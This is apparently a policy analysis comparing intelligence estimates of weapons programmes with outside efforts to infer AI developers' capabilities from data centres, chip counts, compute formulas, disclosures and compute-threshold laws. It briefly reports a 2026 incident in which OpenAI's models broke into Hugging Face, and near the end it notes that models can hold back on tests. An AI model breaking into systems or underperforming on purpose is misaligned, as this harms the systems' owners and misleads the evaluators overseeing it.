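People still disagree about how much political pressure affected the Iraq estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *System Failure or Sudden Shift?* (2004) argues that the agencies' public assessments were fairly reasonable until October 2002, which would be odd if a long-standing weakness in their methods had caused the overestimate. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, and every analyst it asked denied that this had happened.

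Analysts might not admit to yielding to pressure, or even notice it, so Jervis relies more on comparisons. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. American analysts began to misread the aluminium tubes in spring 2001, before there was much pressure on them. They also repeatedly refused, under pressure, to endorse the White House's claims of a working alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda. These comparisons make it unlikely that pressure created the belief in active weapons programmes, but Jervis accepts that it encouraged too much certainty and discouraged second thoughts.

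Pressure probably mattered most just before the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, found no forbidden weapons programmes, and saw the tubes in use as rocket parts, but neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, offers the conjecture that American analysts had realised war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped weighing the evidence seriously.

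### Was the Iraq estimate reasonable?

Jervis's most controversial claim is that better analysis would not have led the agencies to the truth. Saddam had built and used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, had the money and experts to start again, and had obstructed inspectors even though this badly hurt his country. The most plausible explanation was that he had something to hide. Even opponents of the war proposed nothing close to the explanation historians now accept. Jervis thinks the agencies should have reached much the same conclusion, but with much less certainty. He compares their evidence to a case strong enough for a civil court but not a criminal one.

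The WMD Commission agrees that suspicion was a reasonable starting point, but thinks the agencies could have come much closer to the truth. It has the better argument on nuclear weapons. The State Department's analysts saw the same evidence about the aluminium tubes and judged it inadequate, and the Energy Department's specialists had explained why the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. But even the State Department did not conclude that the programme had ended. It thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the means of developing them.

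If a suspected weapons programme turns out not to exist, a forecast that called it nearly certain scores much worse than one that called it probable. An analyst who gave a 60% chance that Iraq had restarted its programme would have had a Brier score of 0.36, against 0.81 for one who said 90% (lower is better). The estimate expressed "moderate confidence", which may sound closer to 60%, but it also called the evidence for a restart "compelling".

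Analysts were too certain partly because they counted the same evidence more than once. Jervis found that they overestimated how many independent sources they had. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories, for example, came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The President's daily briefings made this worse, because several reports from a single source could seem to confirm one another.

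The analysts also gave too little weight to what they did not find. In 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons. The extra effort produced little, but nobody treated that as a reason to doubt that the programmes existed.

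## What analysts without secret sources have found and missed

People outside government also track weapons programmes, using satellite images, scientific journals, trade records and other legal sources. Nobody has scored this open-source analysis as Miller scored 199 official judgements, and people mostly remember the great finds and the embarrassing mistakes. We therefore can't say how often these analysts are right, but we can compare the known cases to see which questions they answer well.

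### Flyorov's letter

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that Soviet research resume.

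Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to hold back papers on fission in 1940. The silence was good evidence because about a hundred papers on the subject had appeared in 1939 alone. It was not proof, since the war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. Flyorov also couldn't tell from the silence how far the Americans had got, and when he wrote, they had not yet run a reactor.

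Stalin also had spies, who reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, credits both scientists and spies with prompting Stalin to start it in late 1942 or early 1943.

### China's missile silos

Open-source analysts made one of their most impressive recent finds in 2021. American officials had claimed for several years that China planned to at least double its number of nuclear warheads, but they gave the public no details, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (2021). Some outside experts were sceptical, and they had reason to be. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency had projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, but the actual number was far lower.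 In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" was under way. Two groups of researchers began searching satellite images of China.

The analysts already had an idea of what to look for. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, had earlier matched a Chinese television clip of a military exercise to satellite images. This led him to a previously unknown missile training area near Jilantai, where China was building new kinds of silo. By early 2021, inflatable domes like those over tennis courts covered some of the construction sites. The domes protected the work from sandstorms and cold and hid it from satellites, but they were so distinctive that analysts could find the other sites by looking for them.

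Decker Eveleth, a university student working with the researcher Jeffrey Lewis, found 120 similar shelters in the desert near Yumen. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explain that they used images from the company Planet, whose satellites photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of about 3 metres. These images show little detail, but a shelter is recognisable in them. A sharper image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering China once would take more than 120,000. After finding the field, the researchers could look more closely, and they saw circular pits, and trenches connecting each likely control centre to ten silos.

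Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague, then searched outwards from Yumen and found a second silo field near Hami. *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* reported a third near Ordos. Its author, Lee, works at a US Air Force institute but used images from the European Space Agency.

| Field | Construction began | Public report | Delay | Silos in 2026 count |
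|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | June 2021 | About 15 months | 110 |
| Hami | March 2021 | July 2021 | Under 5 months | 120 |
| Ordos | By mid-May 2021 | August 2021 | About 3 months | 90 |

The delays got shorter once analysts knew what a silo field looked like. Their first figures for Yumen and Hami were also each within 10% of the later counts in the table, which come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports only 14 domes at Hami and cleared ground for another 19 silos, but projects about 110 silos from the layout of the grid.

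US Strategic Command confirmed that it believed the sites were silos, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*, but it wanted money for new American weapons and so had a motive to agree with the researchers. Some Chinese media suggested that the sites were wind farms. This had some basis, since the researchers had found wind turbines elsewhere in China with similar spacing. Better evidence came by late 2021, when workers had removed the shelters from more than 40 sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* describes what appear to be silo hatches underneath, and anyone could buy the images and check for them.

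Analysts have had much more trouble working out what is in the silos. Lewis suspected in 2021 that China would move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an enemy would have to attack them all. Eveleth was neutral. The size of the arsenal depends heavily on what the silos hold. Kristensen's group estimated that China's ICBMs then carried about 185 warheads. Filling the first two fields with single-warhead missiles would raise this to about 415, and using three-warhead missiles would raise it to 875.

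In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. Korda's team had been watching the silo fields with commercial satellites, but *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) acknowledges that the team could not find enough evidence to corroborate this. The Pentagon may have relied on spies or intercepted messages. A satellite photograph cannot even show for certain that a silo is finished, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*.

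### Buildings that hide their purpose

Analysts usually need somebody to tell them where to look for a centrifuge plant, because it can look like any other factory. A missile silo is easier to find because it sits in the open and has a recognisable shape.

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of Natanz and concluded that it was probably a centrifuge plant. The images showed enormous halls being built underground, which an ordinary fuel factory would not need. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant. Iran planned to install some 50,000 in the underground halls.

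The images were taken before workers covered the halls with earth. They also let analysts check the exile group's claims, which were not always reliable. In 2015 the group said it had found another secret enrichment site, in Tehran, but researchers traced its photograph of a vault door to an Iranian safe company's website.

Nobody gave the public a similar tip about the reactor that Syria built from about 2001, with North Korean help, at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Syria hid the reactor's shape behind ordinary-looking walls and a false roof, and pumped water from the river so that it needed no cooling tower. Commercial satellites had photographed the building by 2003, but outside analysts apparently did not notice it until after Israeli aircraft bombed it in September 2007. Once news reports gave a rough location, the Institute found the building in old images within weeks. American intelligence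 had seen it earlier without knowing its purpose. Israel had obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed that it was a reactor.

The North Korean case is less clearly a failure. In 2018, after press reports of a secret enrichment plant called Kangson, Lewis's team and the journalist Ankit Panda identified it as a large building near Pyongyang. The building had a security wall, and its roof was sometimes free of snow when nearby roofs were white, so something inside was probably producing heat. But Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, argued in 2020 that it lacked some features of an enrichment plant and more likely made centrifuge parts. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges, and the IAEA found that the room matched the main building at Kangson. The original identification now looks right, but outside images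 alone had not been enough to settle the question in the six years before that.

Analysts can find large outdoor construction much more easily than activity inside a building. Researchers who now study AI data centres from satellite images face the same limit.

### The 3,000 Chinese warheads

In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear warheads. The team had collected a lot of material on the tunnels where China keeps missiles, and the tunnels were real. But Zhang argues in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that China built them to protect a few hundred weapons from a first strike. The amount of room a country has for warheads is a poor guide to how many it has made.

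A better limit comes from nuclear material. If each warhead needs both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, then

largest possible arsenal = the smaller of (plutonium ÷ plutonium per warhead) and (uranium ÷ uranium per warhead)

*No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) used estimates that China had 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium would be enough for 450 to 600 warheads, at 3 to 4 kg each, and the uranium for 640 to 1,060, so plutonium set the limit. Kristensen estimated that China had only 240 warheads, because countries keep some material in reserve and China had few missiles and aircraft to carry the weapons. The Georgetown team had counted even short-range missiles that carried conventional warheads.

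The team also misread a satellite image of a valley near Kunming as showing a base for long-range missiles, apparently following a post on a Chinese internet forum. Kristensen laid a picture of the missile's launcher over the image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it.

Lewis and Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, investigated the sources for the warhead numbers. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) sets out what they found:

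- In 1986 an American writer, Bradley Hahn, published estimates of China's arsenal in the magazine *Navy International*.
- In 1995 a Hong Kong magazine apparently copied Hahn's figures with small changes.
- A mathematics professor summarised the Hong Kong article in an online discussion, but misremembered its source as a leaked Chinese military document.
- Another participant, who had not read the article, added an inaccurate list of places where China made nuclear material.
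- That list reappeared in an essay under a Singapore student's name, and Chinese bloggers discussed the essay.
- Karber's team cited the bloggers.

The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024, which is only about a fifth of the estimated 3,000 even after several years of rapid growth.

Estimates that combine several kinds of evidence have been accurate in at least one case that outsiders could check. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague estimated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. Just before they published, the government declassified the true number, 5,113. But the United States releases budgets, treaty data and old documents that China does not, so its arsenal is the easiest to estimate.

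### Confirmation and repetition

Someone who counted the Hong Kong article, the online discussion, the essay and the blogs as separate sources would have thought the claim much stronger than it was. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent source is three times as likely to report it if it is true. Then

odds afterwards = odds before × 3ⁿ

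where n is the number of independent sources. Six of them would raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If five of the six simply copied the first, n is 1, and the probability rises to only 25%.

Sources can share a mistake without copying one another word for word. Different people found the three silo fields, using images from different satellites, but they all relied on the resemblance to Jilantai. If Kristensen had been wrong about Jilantai, the others could have been wrong in the same way. Satellite images of pits, taken before the domes went up, and of hatches, taken afterwards, were better confirmation because they did not depend on the domes. The Pentagon's sources were probably independent too, although outsiders can't check how independent they were.

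It helps to ask whether the second piece of evidence could have contradicted the first. Removing the domes might have revealed the foundations of wind turbines, but another blog post about the same essay could not have revealed anything about China's warheads.

### Corrections in public

One advantage of published analysis is that strangers can check it. *Research in the Internet Age* (Kulacki, 2011) criticised the Georgetown study's use of sources on the day the *Washington Post* reported the study. Kristensen published his calculations three days later. One of the Chinese bloggers the team cited had already noticed the similarity between the Hong Kong article and Hahn's figures. Lewis and Eveleth had told people that construction at Yumen began after February 2021, but they corrected the date to March 2020 after looking at older images.

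Secret estimates have far fewer readers than public ones, and most of the people who do read them can't see the underlying evidence. The specialists who doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges had to make their case mainly inside the government. An error in a secret estimate can also go unnoticed for decades, until historians read the document. Outsiders see mistakes in public estimates almost immediately, which makes the public record look worse by comparison.

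A published correction may not reach everyone who read the mistake. Lewis said the *Post* would not print his letter about the Georgetown study, and Kristensen expected people to remember the headlines about 3,000 warheads. The study had less effect on people with access to secret information. A defence official quoted in Space War's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* said it had not changed the Pentagon's assessment.

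Publishing findings also shows a target what outsiders can see. China could avoid using the same domes next time, much as India learned from an American satellite photograph in 1995 how to hide its later test preparations.

### Will hiding or finding get easier?

Open-source analysts have much better tools than they had in 2010. Most affordable satellite images then had a resolution of about a metre, and several companies now offer 25 centimetres. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, and an analyst can compare two radar images to detect that vehicles have disturbed a dirt road. But Korda warns that few analysts have formal training, and that fake or altered images will make mistakes more likely.

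Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that new technology could also make weapons programmes easier to hide. AI could replace some of the experts a programme needs, and 3D printing could let it make parts without large factories or suspicious imports. AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of a programme, but Allison and Herzog think concealment may improve faster than detection, because companies develop general-purpose AI for profit, whereas governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis.

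To explore this, they simulated ten years of competition between concealment and detection. Detection starts at 50 points and concealment at 20. In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year 3 and another 4 in year 7. Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, at one of three speeds. States begin a secret weapons programme about once every 20 years. Detection is almost certain to succeed while it is well ahead, but its chance drops quickly towards 10% once concealment takes the lead.

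These assumptions largely determine the result. To a good approximation,

expected undetected programmes = 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which concealment leads

With slow AI progress, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years of the decade give 0.17 undetected programmes per decade, the same as the full simulation. With the fastest progress, concealment overtakes detection after about one year, and the figure is 0.40. Large early investments in detection reduce the slow-progress figure almost to zero, but the fast-progress figure only from 0.40 to 0.39. If states become more willing to attempt a programme when they expect to escape detection, the fast-progress figure rises to 1.44 without the investments and 0.90 with them.

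Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They did not base the points or the growth curves on data about how often analysts have found secret sites. A different starting gap would also change when concealment takes the lead. They chose the rate of one attempt every 20 years partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, including those in Iran and Syria. That count leaves out undiscovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

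## Inferring capability from computing power

Training compute requires chips, buildings and electricity, so an outsider who can measure the buildings can try to work out how capable the models are. The outsider must estimate how many chips a building holds, then how much training compute the developer got from them for one model, and then how capable a model that much compute would produce. Each estimate depends on the one before, so errors build up.

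### From buildings to chips

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub tracks large American sites using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its main method is to estimate how much power a site could use from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in an image, count the units, and use typical industry figures to estimate how much heat they could remove.

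*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by an analyst who had worked on Epoch's project, explains what to look for. The main hall is usually the largest building and has a flat, pale roof. Cooling towers have rows of large round fans, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small ones. Backup generators stand in neat rows without visible fans.

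The study tries this on Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marking two substations, one of 8 megawatts (MW) and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so an analyst could guess it would also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had asked for 300 MW in all. Epoch's method, based on cooling equipment, gave a much wider range of about 200 to 500 MW.

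To turn power into chips, an analyst can use

chips = site power / (power per chip × overhead)

where the overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that its computers use. Suppose that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and that the overhead is 1.25. A 300 MW site could then run about 171,000 H100s, and Epoch's range corresponds to between 114,000 and 286,000. Colossus had a stated capacity of 200,000 chips.

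The rough agreement is encouraging, but the utility and the company had published a lot about Colossus. Elsewhere, analysts have less to check their estimates against. They can count fans but cannot see how fast they turn, and some Amazon data centres have no clearly visible cooling equipment. They also cannot see which chips are inside. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips do nearly twice as much work as H100s for the same power, so an analyst who has the power right but the chip wrong can misjudge computing power by almost a factor of two.

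Official documents can also mislead. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, but the available permits covered 15. An estimate based on substations and permits would have missed some of the site's possible power supply.

Company announcements may be even less reliable. In October 2024 the data centre company Khazna said that its 100 MW site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. On 21 April it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken on 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel did not seem nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

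Satellite images are a good check on construction. Once a hall has a roof, thermal images may help show whether it is running. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

An analyst also needs to know who is using the chips. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which have many other customers. Anthropic has depended heavily on such companies, although *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres.

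### From chips to training compute

If an outsider knows which chips a developer used for a model, the training compute is

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If a developer runs 25,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, then

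compute = 25,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Outsiders usually have to guess the number of chips, the utilisation and the time. If each guess could be wrong by up to a factor of two, the result could be wrong by up to a factor of eight in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the errors are independent, the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two, the result is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. That still leaves a range from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

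The peak speed is also uncertain, because developers seldom say which number format they used. The figure of 989 trillion assumes 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the same chip is about twice as fast.

The number of chips used to train a model is often the hardest thing to guess, because a developer uses most of its chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and that only a minority went to the final training runs of the models it released. An outsider who assumed that OpenAI had put all its chips into one model would have overestimated that model's compute, the same kind of mistake that was behind the missile gap scare. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing information about how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside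 frontier labs*. This should make the number easier to guess for Anthropic's models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders rarely find out whether their estimates of it were right. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). He also reported that public estimates had typically been too high.

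According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argued that compute tracks the progress of frontier AI less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

The disclosure does not give a figure for each model, and "most" allows exceptions. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient to customers and investors. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors, and the company used the disclosure to argue for a law that would cover more of its own models.

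Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst who had published estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, revised them the next day in an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Many large models use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text, and only these active parameters count towards the compute. Nesov's old and new guesses were roughly as follows:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
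|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Text fragments per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |

Since the amount of text is the number of parameters (N) times the number of fragments per parameter (r), the usual approximation for training compute becomes

compute = 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

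The earlier guesses give 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the revised ones give 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. Calculating from the number of chips and their speed gives nearly the same totals. If we assume 90 days at 40% utilisation, 50,000 chips at 8-bit speed would do 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and 25,000 at 16-bit speed would do 7.7 × 10²⁵.

Both sets of guesses are therefore consistent with the formulas. Nesov had also tried to match Anthropic's profit margin on serving its models, assuming the chips worked at 60 to 70% of their limits. At about 40%, serving a model of a given size costs more, so the same margin implies a smaller model. The earlier assumptions were each plausible and agreed with one another, so comparing them could not reveal that the total was four times too high.

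Outsiders can also overestimate compute by starting from what a model can do. In that case,

compute = compute the model would have needed with older methods / gain in algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency has improved sixfold but an analyst assumes threefold, the estimate of compute will be twice the true figure.

This kind of overestimate can make outsiders complacent. Someone who believes that a capability took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP will not worry much about a rival that can use only 10²⁶ FLOP. If the capability actually took 7 × 10²⁵, the rival already has enough compute and may lack only the methods.

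### DeepSeek's cheap models

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown how wrong such estimates could be when a developer trains models efficiently. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. At $2 per GPU hour, that would cost about $5.6 million.

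In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as expected.

Outsiders could partly check DeepSeek's claim because anybody could download V3. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each fragment, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives

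6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the reported hours would allow at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two figures match if DeepSeek achieved about a third of the 16-bit peak speed, which is unremarkable. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a broadly comparable model released five months earlier.

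DeepSeek had said that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, but many headlines gave it as the whole cost of building the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions, and had spent well over $1 billion on hardware. Some American executives suspected that DeepSeek had obtained banned chips. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have saved it some of the work.

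In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 used 512 H800 chips and cost about $294,000. It also acknowledged using older A100 chips for preparatory experiments. It denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models, but said that the web pages in its training data might contain some of their outputs. DeepSeek did not publish a full count of its chips, so outsiders still do not know how much computing power supported the research.

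The low cost of the final run therefore seems to have been real, but it was a poor guide to what another company would have to spend to do the same from scratch. It also departed less from the earlier trend in costs than investors thought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly in line with this trend.

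### How fast efficiency improves

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's capability index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A small developer could then build systems with capabilities that only the richest companies can produce now.

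The rate is rather uncertain. A 2024 Epoch study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right, but an analyst projecting two years ahead would get eight times less compute from the Epoch estimate and 36 times less from the other.

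These estimates also depend on the compute figures that Anthropic has now questioned. To measure efficiency, researchers compare how capable models are with how much compute went into them. If they overestimate the compute recent models used, they will underestimate how much efficiency has improved. They may then use that low rate to estimate the next model's compute, and overestimate that too.

The rate of efficiency improvement may also differ between developers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of four at 10²⁵ FLOP. A rate measured on the largest models could therefore exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up.

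Training compute can also leave out some of what made a model capable. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Training the small model may use little compute, but the small model still depends on the work that went into the large one. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's Opus models may have come partly from distillation.

### Laws that start at 10²⁶ FLOP

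Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate its training compute before the model is finished and ready to test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model and counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

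A developer with such a model must publish certain safety information when it releases the model, and must report serious incidents to the state. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar rules, and lists which companies to cover among the main decisions California still faces.

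Anthropic's disclosure means most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below SB 53's threshold. The company can still have duties under the law if it has trained, or started to train, even one larger model, but the requirements for releasing a frontier model do not apply to the smaller models. A regulator would also have trouble catching a developer that misreported its compute. In the example with 25,000 H100s, the central estimate is below the threshold, but the plausible range extends to six times above it.

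McCandlish said that relying on the threshold had also kept a serious incident outside regulation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the law ties several of its definitions of a critical safety incident to frontier models, so the threshold affects which incidents count. But some of those definitions also require a death or injury, so a lower threshold might not have covered the break-in.

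Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so it expects the lower threshold to newly cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is already presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute on other grounds.

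A lower threshold would help for a limited time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months, or in about 27 months at the slower rate of 2.8 times a year. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so on the sixfold estimate a model released in December 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from September 2025 with only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's proposal would roughly restore the law's original reach, but lawmakers would soon have to lower the threshold again.

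Each reduction in the compute threshold also brings in more models that pose little danger. Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. California could limit the burden by keeping its revenue test for the heavier duties, but a small company with an unusually efficient method would then be exempt from those duties.

McCandlish suggested that laws should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. California may move in that direction. In November 2026, a state report prepared with expert advice recommended baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to limit how much work AI systems do to improve themselves, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such rules would cover some models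 that a compute threshold misses, but regulators would need much more access to developers to enforce them.

### What computing power can still show

Anthropic's disclosure concerns the final compute of individual models, but researchers also need chips to test ideas, most of which fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Davidson is right that many methods show their benefits only in large training runs, a developer with few chips will struggle to discover them, although it may be able to copy them later. A large supply of chips is therefore decent evidence that a company can stay near the frontier, even if its released models are small.

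The most capable models may also still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Fable and Mythos probably exceeded that amount, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too, and notes that the company's statement is consistent with this. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since are three times as efficient, as Nesov guesses, a developer with those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. If the worst dangers appear only in models at that level, monitoring compute would still identify most developers who are close to building one, at least for a while.

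Outsiders know much more about developers' spending than they did a few years ago. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. They show $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) compares the nearly $10 billion the company spent in the third quarter alone with $433 million in all of 2023, and finds that OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, by about three times a year.

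These figures make it possible to estimate a company's total computing power without counting fans. If Anthropic paid $2 an hour for each H100, $10 billion would pay for about 2.3 million H100s running throughout the quarter. The true number depends on the prices in its contracts and on how much of the money went on other infrastructure, but this estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. Forlini's figure of up to $567 billion is weaker evidence because it covers what Anthropic may spend in future, and spending plans, like announcements about building sites, can change.

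Outsiders can infer much less about any one model from spending figures. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter. The company could train a model well above or well below the legal threshold without visibly changing its accounts. If it had used all its chips on a single model for the quarter, it could have reached about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 70 times the threshold.

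Outsiders can treat that number as an upper limit, much as Kristensen used China's plutonium to estimate the most warheads it could have made. The warhead limit stays useful for years because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes slowly, but a limit on compute becomes a weaker limit on capability every year as developers find ways to do more with the same chips.

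## What released models and public feats reveal

Anybody can pay to use the latest public models and see what they can do, and developers sometimes announce feats that no earlier system had managed. This is more direct evidence of a developer's capabilities than its chips or spending, but the evidence is much more useful for learning what it can do than what it can't.

### What a test result establishes

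If a model solves a kind of problem it has not seen before, its developer has that ability. If the model fails, the developer may still have it, because usually

measured ability ≤ true ability of the public model ≤ ability of the developer's best model

A model's test results can understate its ability because the testers failed to draw it out, because safeguards blocked it, or because the model held back. There is also a release gap between a developer's best public model and its best internal one.

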